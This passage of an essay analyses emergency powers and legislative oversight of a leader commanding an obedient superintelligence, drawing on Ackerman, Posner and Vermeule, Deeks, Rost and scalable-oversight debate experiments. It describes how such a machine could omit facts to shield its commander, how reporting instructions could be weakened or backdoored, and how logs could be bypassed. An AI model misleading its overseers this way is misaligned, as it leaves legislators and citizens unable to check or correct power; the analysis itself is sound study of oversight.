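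An earlier version of the study put the increase at 59%. Lührmann and Rooney explain the method for general readers in *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019). They used ratings by more than 3,000 country experts, who identified 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown, and allowed for differences in economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, democracy eventually collapsed 86% of the time. Their main example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed independent media.

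Selection might still explain much of the result. Countries declare emergencies when already in trouble, and a war or an economic collapse could damage democracy with or without a declaration. A leader who already plans to dismantle democracy is also more likely to declare one. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledged this problem in an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever*, and compared emergencies to a fever, which is a symptom of illness and may also make it worse.

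Bjørnskov and Voigt partly address this by separating natural disasters, which governments don't cause, from terrorism and domestic unrest, which they may provoke. A hurricane in 1930 gave Rafael Trujillo, the new president of the Dominican Republic, a pretext to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and he ruled for decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt also find that countries take longer to return to normal when an emergency gives the executive more additional power. This is the most worrying result for superintelligence, because even temporary command of a superintelligence would give a leader more power than almost any past emergency has.

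The best-known warning is Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution. It let the president use the army and suspend basic rights when public order was in danger, but parliament could cancel his measures by majority vote. When parliament did so in July 1930, President Hindenburg dissolved it and reissued the decrees. In 1932 he issued more than 50 emergency decrees, while parliament passed five laws. In February 1933, the day after a fire at the parliament building, Hitler's government had him suspend civil liberties under the same article, and they stayed suspended until the Nazis fell.

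Here too, the conditions that led to emergency rule may explain part of the outcome. Germany was in a depression and its parties couldn't form a majority, so decrees partly filled a gap that parliament had left. The same article had worked as intended in November 1923, when President Ebert gave emergency authority to the head of the army, General Hans von Seeckt, after Hitler's first attempt to seize power. Seeckt returned it about three months later.

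Other emergencies have ended on time. The Roman Republic appointed about 90 dictators over three centuries, and according to Bruce Ackerman none exceeded the six-month limit. In February 2022 Canada's government gave up emergency powers after nine days, while the Senate was still debating them. France also ended the emergency it declared after the November 2015 Paris attacks, but only after two years, and after parliament had made some of the emergency powers permanent.

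Rome's rules help to explain its record. The official who appointed a dictator couldn't appoint himself, so he had little reason to exaggerate a crisis. The dictator also needed the Senate's money and the army's obedience, but a commander with a superintelligence might need neither.

### Threats that don't end

Past emergencies were temporary largely because wars and depressions end. Rozenshtein argues that AI removes this limit. Hostile states and groups could use it to search constantly for weaknesses in power grids, banks and water systems, so the threat would never clearly end. In his example, a foreign attack on infrastructure leads the president to invoke the emergency economic law, the Defense Production Act and inherent power within hours. AI systems begin monitoring network traffic and financial transactions. The crisis might pass in 48 hours, but the monitoring continues, and the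 next emergency adds to it.

*Terrorism and Democratic Recession* offers some indirect support, tentatively concluding that terrorism harms democracy mostly by speeding up the growth of the state and damaging politics. On that view, formally ending an emergency would do little good if the government kept what it had built.

A constant threat doesn't have to mean a constant emergency, though. States already live with daily hacking attempts, and AI can repair weaknesses as well as find them. Rozenshtein's argument is strongest if attackers keep a lasting advantage, and nobody yet knows whether they will. Courts may also be less deferential than he expected. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's tariffs four months after Rozenshtein cited them as an example of emergency power.

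His more troubling point is that the president's own AI might decide what counts as an emergency, and could do so without lying. Suppose foreign systems probe the country's networks 300 times a day, and the AI correctly estimates that each probe has a one in 1,000 chance of being the start of a major attack. If the chances are independent, there is a 26% chance each day that at least one probe is the start of an attack. A president could truthfully announce every morning that the country faced about a one in four risk of major attack, and whoever had set the threshold for an emergency would already have decided whether that risk was high enough to declare one.

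Congress could borrow Rome's solution and bar whoever declares an emergency from gaining power by it. Either a panel with its own analysts would declare the emergency and the president would take temporary command, or the president would declare it and someone else would take command. Either rule would slow the response, but a panel that was always on duty might decide within minutes.

### Ackerman's rising supermajority

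Bruce Ackerman proposed a different remedy after the terrorist attacks of 2001. The executive could act alone for a week, or for two weeks if the legislature wasn't in session. A majority of legislators could then extend the emergency for two or three months. Further extensions would last two months each and would need 60% of the votes the first time, 70% the second time and 80% after that. The table below shows the votes needed in a House of Representatives with all 435 members voting, if the first extension lasted two months. The last column again assumes that a day of the machine's work equals between a month and a year of human thought.

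| Vote | Approximate day | Votes needed to continue | Votes that would end it | Machine's work by then, in human thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 218 | 218 | 7 months to 7 years |
| Second | 67 | 261 | 175 | 6 to 67 years |
| Third | 127 | 305 | 131 | 11 to 127 years |
| Fourth and later | 187 | 348 | 88 | 16 to 187 years |

Most legislators would support the first extension because the public was frightened. As the fear faded, an ever smaller minority could end the emergency by voting against an extension, which would give the president a reason to use his powers mildly. The governing party also couldn't present itself as the country's only defender, since it would need the opposition's votes. If the emergency lapsed, the president couldn't declare another under the easier rules. The vote threshold for a new one would start at the level the old one had reached and fall over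 the following months.

A president could still try to win the votes by hiding his mistakes. Ackerman would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to every document. In the United States, that majority would go to whichever party didn't hold the presidency, even if it controlled Congress.

The scheme is well designed for detention without trial, which does more harm the longer it lasts, but it is much less suited to acts that can be completed in hours. A president who had sole command for a week could copy the opposition's messages, disable a rival state's data centres, or retrain the machine to obey him permanently. Even if the House voted almost unanimously against him on the seventh day, he might no longer need its approval.

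Ackerman was also writing about terrorism, which he thought could cause panic but couldn't destroy the state. He meant emergency measures chiefly to reassure people and prevent a second attack. A rival's superintelligence might threaten the state's survival for years, and 88 legislators could then end a defence the country still needed. He expected repeated devastating attacks to keep support above 80%, but legislators might never learn of attacks their own superintelligence had prevented.

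The scheme would work better with limits on what the president could do before the first vote. He could repair networks and block attacks, for example, but not retrain the machine, change its standing instructions or act against legislators, courts or political parties. Ackerman, too, would forbid many extreme measures throughout an emergency. An obedient machine would also make deadlines easier to enforce. Human officials might keep obeying a popular president after his authority had lapsed, but the machine could be instructed in advance to reject emergency orders from the eighth day unless the legislature had entered a code.

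Ackerman considers a constitutional amendment along these lines a "nonstarter" in the United States and suggests a statute instead. A president could veto the statute, and a later Congress could repeal it during a panic.

### Whether legal limits bind in a crisis

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule think this approach puts too much faith in law. *The Executive Unbound* (2010) argues that legislators and judges lack the information, speed and public support to resist a president during a crisis, and so defer to him. Laws such as the National Emergencies Act were supposed to restrain presidents but have mostly failed. Vermeule's *Self-Defeating Proposals* (2011) argues against Ackerman's scheme in particular. If politicians are too frightened or partisan to respect existing limits, it is hard to see why they would adopt stricter ones and then obey them.

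Posner and Vermeule think politics keeps presidents from doing as they please. A president needs votes, allies and public trust, and people who suspect him of exaggerating a threat will cooperate less. Even an honest president therefore has reasons to accept limits that show he can be trusted, such as appointing members of the other party or allowing an independent inquiry.

The record partly supports them. Hindenburg got around parliament's vote in 1930, and Congress couldn't end the border emergency in 2019. But Truman gave back the steel mills, and the 2026 ruling forced Trump to replace his tariffs with ones under a different statute, which capped them at 15% and limited them to 150 days unless Congress extended them. Law also makes political resistance easier to organise. When South Korea's legislators voted down martial law in 2024, everyone from the soldiers to the president could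 see that he no longer had authority for it. A fixed deadline also helps, because opponents know when to object without first having to agree on whether the president has gone too far.

*The Anti-Emergency Constitution* (Tribe and Gudridge, 2004) criticises the idea of setting the constitution aside in times of great danger. The criticism applies to any emergency regime, even a carefully limited one, because writing down how command passes to the president could make the transfer seem normal.

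Posner and Vermeule's argument depends on the president needing other people's cooperation, and a superintelligence would reduce that need. If they are right that only politics restrains a president in a crisis, giving the president temporary command of a superintelligence would weaken that restraint. Their scepticism about statutes would then be a reason to build limits into the machine before a crisis, and to prevent whoever takes command during the crisis from changing them.

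## Whether overseers can check a commander when the machine supplies their information

A legislature that votes on the seventh day of an emergency needs to know what the commander did during the first six. A court can't suspend an order it doesn't know about, and voters can't punish an abuse they never hear of. Much of this information would come from the superintelligence, which would obey the commander these overseers are trying to check.

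Supporters of a single commander, whether a president or an agency, can answer many objections by promising oversight. Sceptics reply that overseers would see only what the commander let them see. Political scientists have long debated a similar question about ordinary government departments. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes one camp that assumes officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. The other assumes that legislators' oversight is enough to prevent this.

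### Officials who know more than their paymasters

The best-known pessimistic model of oversight, from the economist William Niskanen's *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), assumes that the head of a government bureau wants the largest budget he can get, because pay, reputation and power tend to grow with it. The bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a lump sum and has no reason to find out or reveal the lowest cost at which it could do the work.

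In his numerical example, a competitive industry would supply 100 units of a service for 10,000, and consumers would value them at 15,000. The bureau supplies about 167 units for 19,444, exactly what consumers think they are worth, so consumers gain nothing. An analyst looking for waste "should expect no cooperation from the bureau" and would have to work out the true costs from scratch.

The commander of a superintelligence could exploit the same advantage. He might falsely tell Congress that the machine needs twice as many chips, or that it can't do a task he doesn't want done. Congress can check the price of a warship by asking another shipyard, but there might be no second machine to compare with the first.

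Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, object that the legislature in Niskanen's model is strangely passive. It tells the bureau the most it would pay for each level of service, then lets the bureau choose. Real legislatures make the final decision on budgets. When Miller and Moe let a committee bargain with the bureau, the result depends mostly on how the legislature organises itself and its oversight. Niskanen had suggested that committees often want more of a service than other legislators do, as the atomic energy committee did. Miller and Moe hold the legislature responsible for this and argue that it could change it.

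### Police patrols and fire alarms

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, introduced the terms that optimists about oversight use. Legislators on a "police patrol" look for misconduct themselves, while those who rely on a "fire alarm" wait for someone to complain. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, explains that politicians prefer alarms because they spend less time searching, learn about problems that matter to their constituents, and can take credit for solving them. American law makes complaining easier by requiring most agencies, since 1946, to announce that they are considering a new rule, invite comments and explain their decision from the evidence.

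*Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) finds that Congress oversees the executive branch much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought.

Patrols and alarms both depend on human witnesses. In a patrol, committee staff question officials and read what those officials wrote to one another, and they learn a lot when two accounts conflict. An alarm depends on someone noticing the harm, and people won't know to complain if a machine has secretly copied their bank records.

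Legislators must also decide whom to believe, which McCubbins thinks is harder than getting information. *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* (Bawn 1994) summarises three reasons to trust an informant: he stands to lose something by speaking up, he would be punished for lying, or he wants the same outcome as the legislature. The first applies to a whistleblower who risks his career, and the second to a witness under oath.

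An obedient machine has no career to lose and can't go to prison. It might be built to serve the legislature's interests, but legislators would then have to trust whoever trained it and everyone who could have changed it since.

### The double black box

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes governments' use of AI in secret work as one opaque box inside another. The outer box is official secrecy. Classification hides national security decisions from the public, Congress has too few expert staff to examine them properly, and courts largely defer to the executive. The inner box is the AI. Even its programmers generally can't see why it made a particular recommendation, so the officials who use it can't fully explain their decisions.

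In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, Patel (2025) writes that legislators may not know why an autonomous weapon failed or whether AI produced an important intelligence report. They may not even know which incidents to investigate. Patel adds that government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it.

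Speed adds to the problem. Rozenshtein imagines a foreign AI probing the American power grid at 3:47 one morning. An American system detects the probe within 30 milliseconds and chooses a counterattack in under a second, using authority that officials delegated in advance. Within three minutes, the American system has disabled the other country's air defences. An officer hears about the operation at 3:51, the president hears at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from television. Nobody in this story hides anything from Congress, but the president oversees the operation no better than Congress does.

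People can filter information as well, as Harris and Harris found at some AI companies. One former researcher told them that the government doesn't really know what is happening inside the laboratories. The leaders of a state project could also filter what Congress learns and cite secrecy as a reason.

A superintelligence could explain any decision in plain language, but the explanation might not show legislators how it reached that decision. They would need a simplified account, and the machine would choose what to leave out. If the commander had told it to protect him, it could omit the most important facts without saying anything false.

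### What a clean report is worth

Suppose the machine never makes a false accusation, and overseers think there is a 10% chance that the commander has misused it. They ask the machine, and it reports no misuse.

If 100 of 1,000 commanders in this position are guilty of misuse, the chance that any one of them is guilty starts at 10%. A machine that would report misuse 95% of the time exposes 95 of the guilty. The other 905 commanders get clean reports, and only five of them are guilty, so a clean report cuts the chance of misuse to about 0.6%. A machine that would report misuse only 5% of the time exposes five, and 95 of the 995 commanders with clean reports are guilty, so a clean report cuts the chance only to about 9.5%.

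| How often the machine would report misuse | Guilty commanders with a clean report | All commanders with a clean report | Chance of misuse after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 5% | 95 | 995 | 9.5% |

The overseers would read the same clean report in all three cases. If they believed the machine was in the top row when it was in the bottom row, they would underestimate the danger about 17-fold. They would have done better to ignore the report and keep their estimate at 10%.

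Overseers could test the machine by staging abuses and counting how many it reported. But a test measures how the machine behaves when nobody has interfered with it, and a guilty commander has the most reason to interfere. Suppose the machine reports 95% of the staged abuses, but half of all guilty commanders would first lower that rate to 5%. On average, the machine would then have a 50% chance of reporting a guilty commander, and a clean report would leave a 5.3% chance of misuse.

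False accusations cause a different problem. If the machine carried out 10,000 orders a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a committee would get ten false alarms every day. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes how the Supreme Court may start to ignore an appeals judge who dissents too readily, including the dissents it should have read. Informants can also be biased, as when students complain about marks that are too low but never about marks that are too high. The paper concludes that voters can rely on an election challenger's warnings only if they can check the facts with almost no effort. A committee overseeing a superintelligence would need facts it could check as easily.

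### Experiments with weaker judges

AI researchers use the term scalable oversight for the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge, human or machine, picks one. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one model argue for an answer. A committee that relied on the commander's machine would be in the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

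*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods, along with variations on debate, on 507 people recruited online. Each question had one true and one false answer and came from one of ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well. About half the participants started with a mistaken general belief about their subject. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments, in three turns of up to 100 words for each side.

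Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser, who argued for the true answer in some sessions and the false one in others, did not change accuracy significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining people's separate judgements in a vote that gave more weight to confident voters worked best, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Accuracy did not improve further when people discussed the debate in a group before answering again.

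These results favour a legislature that hears two sides and then votes. But 57.6% accuracy is only modestly better than the 50% expected from a coin toss, and even the weighted vote was wrong in about a third of cases. The participants were also judging a model much weaker than a superintelligence.

Weaker AI judges benefited from debate less reliably than people did. Among judges with no planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges, some with planted false beliefs, discuss what they had read. Panels that mixed different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels made up of seven copies of one model went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change small enough to be due to chance. In these panels, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often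 than wrong ones. A legislature that wanted several AI opinions would therefore do better to get them from different models.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments that also found judges less accurate with one adviser than with two opposed ones. Many of the human judges' mistakes arose because the lone adviser obscured the relevant evidence. The lone adviser had to defend a wrong answer half the time, which some researchers consider an unfair test of the one-adviser setup. But it is a fair test of whether overseers can check a dishonest commander, because an obedient machine would argue for whatever he told it to.

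In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the forced positions. A strong model answered questions from a set of 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A second copy of the same model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with each answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of the five pairings of strong and weak models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no significant difference in the other two.

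Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its claims. In one pairing where the critic failed to help, reviewers found that the judge had checked the work for itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead, as a busy legislator could easily do.

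A single critique worked as well as a longer debate, which would suit a committee with little time. But Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. Every problem also had an answer that a computer could check, and no such test exists for whether a president ordered surveillance to protect the country or himself.

The best format may also depend on who is judging. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did slightly worse for stronger ones. Legislators facing a superintelligence would be very weak judges, so they might prefer advisers who narrowed the dispute for them. But two advisers with the same hidden loyalty could resolve their disagreement in the commander's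 favour.

All of these methods may fail if the gap in ability is too wide. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels 2025) measures the gap with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for every loss. The paper estimates that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time at a 400-point gap, and less often against stronger systems. Nobody has measured the gap between a committee and a superintelligence, but it would probably be much wider.

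### A separate AI adviser for the legislature

The experiments suggest that the legislature could benefit from its own AI to criticise what the commander's machine reports. This adviser's value would depend on who built it. Suppose the chance of misuse is 10%, the commander's machine would report misuse only 5% of the time, and an independent adviser would catch 60% of what the machine concealed. If neither reported misuse, the chance of it would fall to about 4%. If the adviser were a copy with the same hidden loyalty, it would catch none of the concealed misuse, and the chance would stay near 9.5%.

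That favours an adviser from a different company, with different engineers and training data. But Carro et al. and Elasky et al. both had copies of one model argue against each other, so the two sides were equally capable. An independent adviser might be much weaker than the machine it was criticising. The legislature would have to choose between a capable critic that might share the machine's faults and an independent one that might miss them. The choice would be easiest while several companies had systems of similar ability. If a state project had absorbed all the leading companies, there might be no good independent adviser to buy.

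An allied country might give overseers a source of information independent of the machine. Deeks counts foreign allies, American states and technology companies among the outsiders who can restrain secret programmes, because the government needs their help and they sometimes see what it is doing. Patel is doubtful about the companies, which have pushed hard for the government to use AI in national security and could misrepresent how well their systems work.

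The adviser would also need evidence. Rozenshtein points out that Congress depends on the executive for the information it needs to oversee the executive. An adviser that saw only the documents the commander released could find contradictions in them but couldn't find an order the commander had left out. Congress would have to give the adviser a legal right to the records and a secure place to read them.

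Someone would then have to check the adviser's claims. Deeks proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with a permanent expert staff, and Rozenshtein would revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995. Such experts might not understand a superintelligence's reasoning, but they could check particular facts, such as whether an account was frozen on the date the adviser gave.

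### Reports built into the machine

Engineers could also build the commander's machine to report on him. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could alert Congress to abuses and automatically obey its subpoenas. The commander would find it very hard to intimidate a machine built this way, and it would never forget what it had done, as a human witness might.

Deeks looks to existing laws for what should be reported to Congress. Presidents must already tell Congress about covert operations, and must report within 48 hours when they send forces into hostilities. Patel thinks these laws may not fit, because they assume a limited number of separate actions, while an AI system that supports commanders may run continuously. Congress would have to decide which decisions were worth reporting, whether legislators needed to see training data or simulations, and whether they could understand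 them.

This remedy is part of the machine it is supposed to check, so it shares all the machine's faults. If the commander controls the training, he can weaken the reporting instruction, and the committee will go on receiving clean reports. O'Keefe and colleagues ask how anyone could be confident that a government system had no "backdoors" that would make it behave lawlessly under certain conditions, and leave the question open. Congress could insist that engineers it had chosen write the reporting instruction and approve every later change to it. The reliability of a clean report would then depend on how independent those engineers were.

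### People who could still tell

Harris and Harris recommend that overseers have direct contact with engineers. This is a good way to check a machine's reports, because the engineers don't share its hidden loyalty. It would become less useful as AI took over the research, because engineers who hadn't written the code might know how the machine works only from asking it.

Rozenshtein suggests an inspector general for AI, with technical experts who can see secret systems. He warns that inspectors can become too close to the agencies they inspect, and presidents can dismiss them. Patel sees a similar conflict in the chief AI officers at American security agencies, who have to both promote AI and make sure it respects people's rights. She suggests separating the two jobs, although the officials responsible for protecting rights might then be ignored.

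Protecting whistleblowers takes few resources and should be uncontroversial, but whistleblowers can only report what they know about. If the machine carries out an order without help, only the commander may know about it. Harris and Harris propose a ban on querying a highly persuasive model alone. If the ban covered every sensitive order, it would guarantee a witness. That witness should come from outside the commander's staff, for example from a panel that the opposition helps to choose.

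O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI could give whistleblowers an anonymous, untraceable way to contact Congress. If the executive supplied the system, or if the system ran on the executive's network, the executive could identify everyone who used it. The legislature would have to build the system separately, and officials would have to believe that it had done so.

### Records the commander can't alter

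Harris and Harris briefly recommend "digital chains of custody", meaning records of who handled something and when. Each entry in a log of orders could include a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it. If the legislature and the courts received the latest fingerprint every few minutes, the commander couldn't change or delete an old order without creating a mismatch that anyone could detect. The software would be simple enough for ordinary engineers to write and inspect, so it need not share the machine's faults.

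People could read part of the log without help from AI. Suppose the machine received 10,000 orders a day and auditors read 500, chosen at random. If a campaign against the opposition took 20 orders in one day, the auditors would have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If it took a single order, their chance would be 5%. Auditors reading at random would therefore be much more likely to catch a long campaign than one decisive act.

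A log also doesn't show why someone gave an order. An instruction to look for fraud in bank records could be an honest investigation or a search for an opponent's secrets. The commander could also avoid the log by using a copy of the machine that wasn't connected to it. Auditors could look for hidden work by comparing the log with the data centre's electricity use, which an ordinary meter can measure. But they would have to know about every data centre.

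Most of these records would be secret for years. Patel notes that Congress has required the executive branch to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and the public has learned from them how some programmes worked and whether agencies obeyed the rules. A law could require the same review, after a fixed time, for orders given to a superintelligence. A commander might be more careful if he expected the public to read his orders and still have the power to respond.

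## What democratic accountability would require

Overseers who learn that a commander has abused his power must also be able to act on it. Nearly everyone who wants a state to have a superintelligence says its commander should be accountable, but they disagree about what that could mean when the superintelligence is more capable than the courts, the press, the parties and the voters combined. Some think accountability requires people who can stop or remove the commander, while others would settle for good results.

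### Informing, questioning and punishing

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens thinks the possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is only supplying information. Consequences can be informal, such as having to answer in front of television cameras. Publishing documents isn't enough, because it's possible that no forum will examine them.

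In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost condenses accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. A superintelligence would strain all three.

Transparency suffers when the machine supplies the overseers' information, although records that the commander can't alter would restore some of it. Answerability would suffer less, because a legislature can summon a human commander and ask why he gave an order. It might even improve in one respect, because having one person give orders to one machine would largely avoid what Bovens calls the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials handle a policy that outsiders can't tell who was responsible. But the commander's only answer might be that the machine recommended the order, and legislators might be unable to judge whether the recommendation was sound.

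A superintelligence threatens the power to impose sanctions more than any other part of accountability. A court relies on the police to arrest someone, and a legislature that dismisses a president relies on officials to stop obeying him. If a superintelligence replaces the police and officials and obeys the president, neither decision may have any effect. Sanctions are also the hardest part of accountability to do without. Voters who can still remove a secretive government can make the next one open the files. But even perfect information won't help a legislature if the president can ignore its vote.

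Rost, who is writing about a machine that holds authority itself, considers sanctions the easiest of the three to preserve, provided the machine can't evade them, which is a demanding condition. Rost points out that the three usually fail separately. A central bank may be secretive, for example, but its governor still has to testify and can be replaced. With a system far more capable than its overseers, the three would tend to fail together, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's work for themselves.

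### Dahl's case against guardians

One could argue that a commander with a superintelligence would know so much that he shouldn't have to answer to people who know less. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this kind of idea guardianship, meaning rule by a few people of superior knowledge and virtue. Plato defended it in *The Republic*, and Dahl argued against it in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985), a lecture he gave in Chile and adapted from *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, tests guardianship on nuclear policy. Dahl thought hardly any other policy gave guardianship better support, since few decisions are as complex and none could harm as many people.

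Guardians would need moral knowledge, technical knowledge and virtue. Dahl doubts that nuclear experts have any special moral knowledge. An expert on missiles is no better qualified than anyone else to say whether the president should respond to incoming Soviet missiles by destroying Soviet cities, and may prefer not to think about it.

Experts' technical knowledge also has gaps. American planners put several warheads on each missile, although critics warned that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. As late as 1982, the American centre responsible for warning of a nuclear attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

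Expertise cannot settle every choice. Dahl borrows an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which a new flu is expected to kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice depends on how much risk to take with other people's lives. Most people choose the first programme but prefer the gamble when the same options are worded differently, and sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

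On virtue, Dahl agrees with Lord Acton that power tends to corrupt, and with John Stuart Mill that people's interests are safe only if they can defend them themselves. He also distinguishes delegating authority from giving it away. Voters delegate power to a president and can take it back, but they could remove guardians only by revolution.

Much of Dahl's objection about technical knowledge would not apply to a superintelligence, which could probably have predicted the Soviet response and noticed the missing power supply. Rost accepts that such a machine might meet the standard of knowledge that Dahl thought no human could, so the case against guardianship would need other grounds.

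Those grounds remain strong if a human is in command. His machine would know more, but he wouldn't become more virtuous or gain a better claim to decide which risks other people should run. The machine might give him excellent moral advice, as a defender of guardianship could point out, but an obedient machine would also carry out his orders if he ignored the advice.

*Democracy and Its Critics* also sets out what democracy requires. Van Buuren (2025), in *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, lists effective participation, equal votes, an informed public and control of the agenda. Control of the agenda means that citizens decide which questions they will settle themselves. This would be especially difficult because a commander could settle thousands of questions before the public knew anyone had raised them.

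### Why a well-meaning commander still fails Pettit's test

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked capacity to interfere, whether or not they use it. Under this definition, citizens aren't free if a commander could use a superintelligence to read their private messages and nobody could stop him, even if he is honest and kind and has never done so. They would keep their privacy only as long as he wanted them to, and might start to choose their words carefully. His good character doesn't solve the problem, because he could change his mind or hand over power to someone worse.

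A government can pass Pettit's test if its citizens control it. Van Buuren explains that Pettit wants both elections and ways to contest decisions between elections, such as the separation of powers, public inquiries, ombudsmen and tribunals. A commander could therefore pass the test if other people had effective means to stop him.

A ruler's good character isn't enough. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (Hall, 2026) describes how Frederick the Great of Prussia supported religious tolerance and the abolition of torture, but left no institutions that bound his successors to his values. Hall makes a similar criticism of the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, because Anthropic interprets and enforces the document itself and can rewrite it at any time. A president who wrote standing instructions for his own superintelligence would have the same power over them.

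Hall contrasts Frederick with the English Crown after 1688. The Crown kept its bargains with lenders because it needed Parliament's money and because Parliament could credibly threaten to remove it. A commander whose superintelligence could earn money and defend him would have neither reason to keep his promises.

Someone who cares mainly about results would answer that power does no harm unless someone misuses it. A commander who cured cancer and ended poverty might do far more for people than a government that spent decades debating how to do it. Checks also sometimes block good orders. The philosopher Joseph Raz offers some support for this view. He thinks an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People must be able to judge its record, even if they don't follow its reasoning.

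Rost calls good results the strongest argument for giving AI authority. Some results would be easy to check, such as whether fewer people were dying of cancer. But it would be much harder to know what another commander would have achieved, and the machine could influence the statistics used to judge it. Better statistics might not help, because it might take something as capable as the machine to tell whether they still measured what mattered.

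The appeal to results also leaves open what to do if the results become bad. People would then need a way to remove the commander, and they would have to create it before he could stop them. People who care about good results therefore have a reason to want checks too.

### Rost's six tests

Rost mainly considers a superintelligence with limited authority of its own, for example to check whether countries are keeping a treaty. Humans could suspend or replace it, and its mandate would expire unless they renewed it. Rost assumes it is at least trying to do its job, then applies six tests. The superintelligence fails four because it is so much more capable than its overseers. Whether it passes the other two depends on technical progress.

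| Test | Result for a machine with its own authority | Whether this applies to a human commander |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens follow the reasons for its decisions? | Fails, because no human may be able to follow its reasoning | Partly, since he can give reasons but may not understand the machine's advice |
| Accountability: must it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress | Partly, since people can question and punish him unless the machine protects him |
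| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress | In a different form, since the machine obeys but he might resist |
| Non-domination: can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, because it could overcome their resistance | Yes, for as long as the machine obeys him |
| Subsidiarity: does it do only what lower levels of government can't? | Fails, because it could do almost everything better | Mostly, since he would face the same pressure to take on more |
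| Resilience: could government cope if it failed? | Fails, because too much depends on one system | Yes |

Rost thinks better institutions might fix the failures on subsidiarity and resilience. For subsidiarity, independent reviewers could enforce clear limits on the machine's job. Those limits would be under constant pressure, because legislatures would want to give a successful machine more work and would probably forgive it for exceeding its mandate in a crisis. Many problems also span more than one job.

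The European Union already has a weak safeguard of this kind. National parliaments can object that a proposed law deals with something their countries should handle themselves. When twelve parliaments objected to a proposal in 2012, the European Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support in the Council, where member governments vote. The rules would have allowed the Commission to continue despite the objections.

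A state could make itself more resilient by using several systems that check one another. If they all obeyed the same commander, however, they would protect the state from a faulty system but not from the commander.

Rost thinks addressing the failures on legitimacy and non-domination would require new political theory, since existing theory assumes that rulers and citizens have roughly similar minds. This seems too pessimistic about non-domination when a human is in command. The commander is no more intelligent than other people, and if they could cut him off from the machine, he would be an ordinary citizen again. Cutting him off would be difficult, though, because he would have the machine's help while they tried.

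According to Rost, existing institutions get mixed results on tests taken from democratic theory. Central banks do fairly well on accountability, for instance, while a secret algorithm that helps American judges with sentencing does poorly on legitimacy. Rost offers this as a reply to critics who might object that a superintelligence was bound to fail such tests. The mixed results show that the tests can separate good arrangements from bad ones. They don't settle whether citizens must always be able to follow a government's reasoning, and someone who cares only about outcomes would say they needn't.

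### Whether superintelligence would end liberal democracy by default

The political theorist Daniel Deudney offers a way to think about what a superintelligence would do to democracy. According to Inoguchi's (2008) review of Deudney's *Bounding Power*, he argues that people are safe when something restrains violence. That can be a physical restraint, such as a mountain range or the absence of advanced weapons, or one that people have to build, such as a constitution. Deudney calls order that comes from mutual restraint "negarchy". It avoids both anarchy, where nobody is in charge, and hierarchy, where some people rule the rest.

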